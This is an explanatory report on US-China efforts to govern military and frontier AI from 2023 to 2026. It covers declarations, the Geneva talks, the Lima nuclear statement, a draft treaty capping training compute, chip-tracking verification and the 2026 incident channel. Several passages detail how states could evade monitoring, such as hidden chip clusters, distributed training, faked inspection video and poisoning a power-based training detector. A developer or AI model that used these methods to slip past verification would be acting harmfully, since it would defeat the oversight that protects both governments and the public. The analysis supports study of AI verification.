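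States that endorse the declaration promise to follow ten measures. They should define each system's purpose clearly, test it throughout its life, and have senior officials oversee the riskiest systems. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures cover all military uses of AI, including payroll and promotions as well as weapons.

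The declaration is not legally binding and would give a rival fairly little information about a state's military AI. It calls for military AI to be auditable, but only by the state's own defence personnel. Each state also promises to release "appropriate information" about how it is implementing the measures, but decides for itself what is appropriate. The declaration sets no rules for encounters between autonomous craft, requires no markings, designates no off-limits areas and does not mention nuclear weapons. It mainly encourages each military to manage its own systems well, which makes accidents less likely but does not help two rivals respond when an accident happens.

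By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration. That rose to 47 later that month, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, and to 54 by the following March. China and Russia did not endorse it, so the United States shared this political commitment mostly with friendly states. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Washington was also using voluntary norms to fend off calls for a binding ban on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban could reasonably see the declaration as a substitute for the law they wanted.

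The endorsing states held their first full meeting in March 2024 and divided the follow-up work among three groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain sharing the chairs (Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). China did not join the process. In 2026, it reached an understanding directly with the United States on human involvement in military decisions.

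China did sign the Bletchley Declaration on civilian frontier AI, issued on 1 November 2023 at a summit on AI safety to which Britain had invited governments and companies. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union also signed. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or because people failed to control them. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, cooperating where appropriate.

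The Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing specific of its signatories, who did not have to delay a model, report an accident or let anyone inspect their laboratories. Its value was that the United States and China publicly accepted the same description of AI's dangers, including loss of control. The Bletchley summit also led to further summits and to the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

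### Why the Geneva talks stalled

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It was the two countries' first official meeting devoted to AI.

American officials told reporters before the talks that the two sides would compare their definitions of "risk" and "safety" and explain their domestic policies (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). They expected no joint statement and were not seeking any particular result, so the lack of an agreement was no surprise. It was more disappointing that the two governments did not hold a second meeting.

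The most common explanation is that the two sides came to discuss different things. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Trading looser controls for Chinese safety commitments would have been a case of linkage, in which agreement on one matter depends on concessions in another. Singer says Washington rejected such a deal in 2024, and he thinks it was right to.

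The delegation lists complicate this account, because both governments sent a mixture of diplomats and people who worked on technology. Yang Tao, a senior official in the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Seth Center, a State Department envoy, and Tarun Chhabra, a White House official for technology and national security, led the American delegation, which came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The lists do not show who spoke or how much the delegates knew about frontier models.

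The evidence that the two governments had different aims is stronger. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI and called for the United Nations to lead on global rules. The White House account includes no such call and mentions concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In a separate commentary, Geopolitechs reported that most Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI than about catastrophic risk. Some thought China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States did, which would make American lectures on safety hard to accept.

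Ryan Hass, a former US official who worked on China policy, puts more weight on poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and results. He wants diplomats to settle both before the next round.

That advice would fix only part of the problem. Better preparation could have kept the technical officials from spending part of their meeting on complaints, but it could not have made Beijing indifferent to the chip controls or persuaded Washington to trade them away. At best, the two governments could have agreed to argue about chips in another forum. Neither delegation had to reach a result, so each also lost little by using the time to restate its position.

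In the same month, American and Chinese experts with ties to their governments held unofficial talks in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes these talks as deeper than the official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been running a similar dialogue since about 2019. David Edelman, a participant, said on the Brookings podcast that governments can pick up ideas from such talks or walk away from them with "total deniability". But the experts could not arrange the next official meeting, and the two governments did not agree to resume formal talks on AI risks until May 2026, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

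### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also said that each country should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

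It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the Lima statement. AI Safety in China credits them with producing it, but *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a news report carried by VOV World, says the talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that the two sides began a working group in 2024 on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders would order a launch. If that group helped produce the Lima statement, narrow talks achieved more than the broad meeting in Geneva.

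The promise was easy to make because neither government appears to have planned to let a machine decide. Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he saw no imminent risk of that. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he said.

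A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that also opposed using AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not speculate about whether or why Beijing had changed its position.

The statement covers only the final decision. It does not restrict AI in early warning, where a system might report missiles that do not exist, or in decision support, where it might assess an enemy's intentions and recommend a response. A president could keep full control of the decision and still order a launch because of a machine's mistake. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision.

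Horowitz and Scharre explained in 2021 why using AI for early warning of a nuclear attack is especially risky. Systems that learn from data need many examples, and there are none of a real nuclear attack. They also tend to perform badly in unfamiliar situations. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false, but an officer with a more impressive system might not have doubted the warning.

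Shoker and colleagues describe a case in which people did defer to the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. A human made the decision to fire, but in their account the ship's Aegis combat system had at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he thought Aegis was more reliable than his own judgement and did not share his assessment.

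Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the Lima promise. The two presidents did not agree to any inspections, and launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. An outside observer can learn something about a patrol drone by watching it at sea, but could see the full workings of a nuclear launch system only in a nuclear crisis. Even an inspector who saw the software could not be sure that nobody changed it afterwards.

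Checking compliance matters less than usual for a promise this narrow. Horowitz and Scharre noted that a government that wants human control of its own weapons can adopt the rule whatever its rival does. A rival that cheated would run a serious risk itself, because its own machine might start a war by accident. Limits on AI in early warning would be harder to accept without checks, since a government might believe that a faster system gave its rival a few more minutes to react.

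When asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." Experts nevertheless still refer to the agreement. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called it helpful, and some Chinese scholars want to extend it to other nuclear powers. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 covers a wider range of military decisions.

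## 2025: designs for agreements that limit AI development

By the end of 2024, the United States and China had agreed on a few principles for AI, but not on any limits to what either could build. During 2025, researchers outside government proposed detailed designs for such limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, most of them from 2025. The proposals overlap heavily and mostly work by controlling the chips used to train AI (often called GPUs).

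Scher and colleagues published one of the most complete designs, a draft treaty of fifteen articles, in November 2025. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to do so safely. The team thinks that could take decades.

### What the draft treaty would ban and allow

The central rule is a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. Member countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to report its plans in advance, open its code and data to review, and use only training methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate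 ceiling of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have published many of these and nobody can withdraw them.

The draft's main ceiling is low, at 10²⁴ operations to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Other proposals set much higher ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten list one ban that would start at 10²⁵ operations and two that would start at 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit.

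Governments have some experience with such thresholds, though not with bans. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent way to check them. Two rival governments would need an independent way to check each other's figures.

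The draft treaty therefore controls chips as well as training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used in AI that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared and monitored site. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could go on running existing models. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

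Countries would also restrict research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that handled daily work. The head of that body could change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

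The draft's inspection system has a serious gap. A country that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But because the council decides by consensus, China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own soil, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Even the Stockholm Document of 1986 gave a suspected state less power to refuse. Washington and Beijing would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies and on the threat to leave the treaty or act alone.

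A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in practice. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to build weapons, and sanctions did not stop it. They also don't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once, and sketch a staged route that begins with confidence-building measures.

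### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit of 16 chips follows from how long training would take on that many. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. A real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years.

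Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and 50 per cent efficiency, which shortens these times to about a week for the lower threshold and two years for the upper one. Either way, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could secretly cross the lower threshold but would need years to cross the upper one. With 1,000 hidden chips, they could cross the upper threshold in 12 days.

Someone might also cheat by linking many small clusters. The draft forbids this and treats chips with a fast enough connection as a single cluster, wherever they are. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that improvements in distributed training could let several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out one large run. Inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small sites.

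Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and sixteen chips could train it in about three weeks instead of five years. A legal run just under the ceiling would by then produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today.

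Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of seven on its own.

The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The chip limits would last only as long as the research restrictions worked.

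In August 2025, Scher and colleagues also thought that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is already outdated, because developers now use AI for major parts of their own safety work. Negotiators would also have to consider how people use existing models, which is much harder to check than whether someone is training a new one.

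### Finding the chips

Inspectors would track new chips, search for hidden ones, and check how known chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. One company builds the most advanced lithography machines, three make the specialized memory, and one, in Taiwan, produces nearly all the most advanced processors. Tracking chips from the factory would reveal any that never reached their declared destination, but it would miss those sold before tracking began. China is also developing its own supply chain.

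The world already has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

In 2025 sellers had records of their own sales, but governments had no complete register of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, were still proposing an American register in September 2026. They also suggest a check that nobody has yet used for export controls, in which officials would pick a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to deliver it to a nearby American embassy. An owner who had sold the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time.

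On-site inspections can confirm how many chips a declared site holds and which ones. They need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments could start them immediately. But hosts can fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers, with serial-number stickers, to replace equipment they had already shipped. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that machines work and to confirm their hosts' identities.

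Live video tours cost less than visits, but a company could now fake the feed with AI. Inspectors can make that harder by asking for unplanned actions, such as opening a particular rack. They won't find an undeclared site through either visits or video. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on known facilities.

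Satellites can search for undeclared sites without the host's permission, but only for large ones. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time, under their faster assumptions, with the outward signs described by them and by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
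| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | A very large site with its own electrical substation |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

Data centres are much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. This is only one public test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the test did not involve deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 could exceed the draft's ceiling a hundredfold in about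 four months.

Electricity records help narrow the search for data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some factories also use power steadily, and a foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records. In April 2026, Ansari rated power monitoring as ready for rough detection, but found no published study of how often it raises false alarms.

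### Checking what known chips do

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still need to find out whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. In principle, the chip could report this itself.

The most advanced on-chip method checks only location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which gives a rough maximum distance to the chip. Engineers have made a basic version work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The method cannot locate a chip that is in a warehouse or switched off, and a skilled operator trying to cheat can distort the timing. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

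Chips that count their own operations would be far more useful for enforcing a training limit, but they are further off. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. H100s already contain performance counters, but their owners can access these through the chip's own software. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and another four years before enough chips have them, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Scher and colleagues hope to save time by adding devices to existing chips, which they think might take one to two years once a secure design exists and inspectors have located the chips.

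Measurements from outside the chip have made more progress. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the electric current for 23.4 hours. He taught a program to recognise the current when the chip was idle or running a trained model, and to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

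The program compares everything else against a recording of honest work, and this recording is its weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the program may learn to accept training. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one disguised run. The program raised no extra alarms on honest work, so inspectors would have had no warning that it had failed.

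The test also used only one chip and a tiny model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips.

Two other tests from 2026 had mixed results. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp, who also measured current, correctly identified training 97 per cent of the time on types of model new to their program. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using data from the chips. But against some disguises that were new to the programs, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for Gargiulo and Kulp, and to 43 per cent for Rahman and Tajdari. A further check raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to at least 98 per cent. In April, Ansari wrote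 that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion. By December researchers had begun to, but not in a working data centre.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Chip monitoring would reveal little about a few researchers working on a better algorithm, so the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom may be critical to frontier development. Following that many people is possible, but foreign officials would be questioning a country's most valuable scientists.

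Whistleblowers could reveal almost any violation, including hidden chips and forged declarations. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Neither interviews nor whistleblowing needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective. Both do need an agreement that gives foreign interviewers access and protects informants, and no such agreement existed in 2025 or exists now. Protection would be least reliable for someone exposing a government's secret project, who would need it most, because that same government would be responsible for providing it. A very small team might also contain nobody willing to talk.

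Researchers are still looking for other ways to check compliance with limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores the options but warns that such work could also guide people trying to evade the rules.

### Why a workable deal may not exist

Inspections can be politically unacceptable even when they work technically. Arms races cost both sides a great deal, and inspections could in principle expose cheating, yet rivals seldom agree to limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

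Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Suppose first that the watching state has only its own spies and satellites. A deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose. S is the value that the deal creates, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an effort that has not succeeded. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. W is the value of a conflict to the cheat once it is armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of the effort. The discount factor δ makes future gains and losses count for less.

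In a hypothetical example without discounting, cheating uses resources worth 1, succeeds 10 per cent of the time and brings an advantage worth 60. The expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. If the deal is worth 20 and the rival notices 10 per cent of failed attempts, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 20, or 3.8, so cheating is worthwhile. If the rival notices 30 per cent, the expected loss rises to 7.4 and the deal can hold.

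Inspections can raise that 10 per cent to 30. But they can also weaken the inspected state by revealing its vulnerabilities, and the inspecting state may be tempted to break the deal and exploit them. If every inspection regime strong enough to deter cheating also reveals too much to be safe, no deal can satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections although he had no banned weapons programme left to hide, because he believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. For most of the Cold War, Soviet–American agreements also limited mainly what each side could watch from outside.

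AI looks like a difficult case because an inspector in a data centre might learn how a rival trains its models, find a way to copy one, or note where a bomb would do the most damage. The draft treaty requires the technical body to protect secrets, but also to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered, including a register of where each country keeps its large chip clusters. The new training runs open to inspection would all be fairly small, which limits what a rival could learn from them, but the same buildings might hold much stronger models trained before the treaty.

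Many proposals try to limit what inspectors need to see. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but too slow for a large training run across many groups. Inspectors would check the cables, not the code. A probe like Kimpson's measures electrical current instead of reading files, though someone must first record readings from honest work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors could later use these to check that an operator had not altered its records, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

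Such checks could greatly reduce the exposure at declared data centres. They help less in the search for hidden ones, because an inspector looking for undeclared chips may ask to enter a military base that has nothing to do with AI. Saddam worried about this kind of access, and better sensors would not remove that concern. The draft allows for more limited physical access at sensitive sites, but these are also good places to hide chips.

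States may accept more exposure if they fear the alternative enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that governments would accept only less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but limits on superintelligence could work even if the balance between openness and secrecy is imperfect. This is plausible if both governments believe that winning the race could destroy them, but not if either thinks it can win safely. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that shared fear would make the deal worth more and successful cheating worth less.

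### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a treaty may not be necessary to stop a state from racing to dominate the others through AI, because rivals would sabotage any state that tried. Rivals could begin by secretly tampering with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. If every great power expected this, none would try to dominate. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

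The idea doesn't require any state to admit a rival's inspectors. It also has some basis in fact, since the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and states have used sabotage against dangerous technology before. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

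But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in the United States, could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would strike. Cyberattacks are easier to threaten but may only cause delay, because the developer would still have its algorithms and probably copies of its models, and could move the work to smaller sites.

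Another weakness is that sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when its intentions are still uncertain, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would recognize. From outside, a data centre training an ordinary commercial model may look the same as one training a superintelligence, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not be visible at all. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Under the threat of sabotage, a developer whose system failed for ordinary reasons might also suspect a foreign attack.

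In Coe and Vaynman's model, strikes and sabotage are among the costly actions that states take when they fail to reach a deal. Even if mutual threats kept the peace, each side would have to keep paying for spies, cyber weapons and defences, and neither would have any assurance that the other was developing AI safely.

Scher and colleagues include the threat of sabotage in their treaty. Members could use cyberattacks, and as a last resort military force, against anyone trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The treaty would define in advance which activities could justify an attack. A suspicious government could first ask its rival for an explanation, and the rival would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. It is hard to believe that a country would keep its promise not to retaliate if its own data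 centres were under attack. Governments answering each other's questions is much easier to imagine, and two of them could agree to do so without the rest of the treaty.

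## 2026: two summits and an agreed incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, during state visits to Beijing in May and Washington in September, and again in Shenzhen in November. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents.

### Beijing in May

After the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold official talks on AI, their first since their one meeting in Geneva two years earlier. The White House presented the visit largely as a commercial success, promising results for American workers, farmers and industry in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

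*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that "Washington came away advertising deals" while Beijing advertised a doctrine. The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments used the phrase, but in Liu's reading they understood it differently. The White House based the relationship on fairness and reciprocity. In September, China's version put "respect" ahead of both.

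Liu calls this ambiguity useful to both sides. The promise to talk about AI was useful in the same way, because the two presidents could agree to it without settling what the talks would cover. Disagreement over that question had spoiled the Geneva meeting, and officials still had to resolve it. Fudan University (2026) was hopeful, writing that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Stanford's DigiChina project was more cautious. Its introduction to a discussion among specialists, in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

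Preparations became public in the summer. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments were planning an AI dialogue. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection to top the agenda in Washington. On 25 July, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (China.com.cn, *Foreign ministry: China willing to work with the US on AI*, 2026).

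Chinese state media and commentators told readers that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The timing weakens this explanation, since the two governments had already agreed in May to talk, but the partnerships may still have made Washington more eager to do so.

### The cargo ship

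On 18 September, six days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The incident took place earlier in the year, during the American war with Iran (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026). An analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo and wrongly identified the material as parts related to nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*,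 2026).

*What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?* (2026), a Chinese blogger's article on Huxiu, retells CNN's story. In this version, the analyst worked for US special operations forces, and aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and said it was completely unfounded. The article also says that the Pentagon declined to comment and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson professed not to know about the matter. Neither government has confirmed the story, so the public account depends on CNN's four sources.

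If American troops had boarded the ship and found ordinary goods, Beijing would have seen an armed raid on a Chinese vessel. A prompt admission that an analyst had trusted a chatbot's mistake might have kept the dispute small. An incident channel would have been less useful before the raid, because American officials would probably not have asked Beijing about the cargo. A government that thinks a ship is carrying nuclear parts has good reason not to warn the country it comes from.

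One analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, officers planned an operation based on it, and another analyst stopped them. A rule that humans must make the final decision would have changed nothing, because humans were already making it. The problem was the information they received, which was also the main thing the Lima statement on nuclear weapons failed to cover.

Neither government has publicly connected the ship to the incident channel. The blogger connects them by their dates. CNN's story appeared on 18 September, the two sides discussed AI on 20 September, and they announced the channel on 26 September. But officials had been planning the AI talks since at least July, so the story cannot have prompted them. The near-miss itself might have, because American officials presumably knew about it months before CNN did, but no public statement shows this.

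### New York in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the American proposal on 19 and 20 September, in talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He told reporters that the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" should move from opacity towards more transparency, as they would with any other cross-border activity.

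China's public accounts were much vaguer. Its state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". When reporters asked the foreign ministry about an emergency channel, a spokesperson referred them to the responsible authorities, according to Huxiu. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also played down expectations, saying the AI hotline was still a concept.

On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry gave a fuller account. The spokesman said that Bessent and He had held the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and that China would stay in close contact about the next steps through the same consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries his remarks in English. *Commerce ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI*, from China's state broadcaster, quotes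 him as calling the two men the lead officials for their sides.

Diplomats and a White House security official led the delegations at Geneva in 2024, but in 2026 the officials negotiating tariffs also led the AI talks. This was practical because the trade teams had already met for eight rounds, their leaders could speak for their presidents, and nobody had to create a new forum. But neither leader's main job is AI, and the forum could stop meeting if the trade talks collapsed. The trade truce, which the presidents extended in September, runs only to 10 January 2027.

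The trade negotiators nevertheless did not take up the most contentious trade question, American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the agenda, Huxiu reports. China had spent part of the Geneva meeting protesting against such controls. Leaving them out allowed the two sides to discuss accidents without first resolving their largest technological dispute. But China also got no relief on chips in return for agreeing to talk, and Beijing could raise the subject again if Washington asked for a larger concession than a phone line.

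On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American ones. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day and told Washington to stop making it, but Chinese officials still came to New York less than two weeks later. The published outcomes of the Washington summit did not mention this dispute either, though in July intellectual property had been one of the expected topics.

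### The two texts of 26 September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results late on the last evening, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the full Chinese list. AI is the seventh item, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

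Each government devoted three sentences to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, which are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" them |
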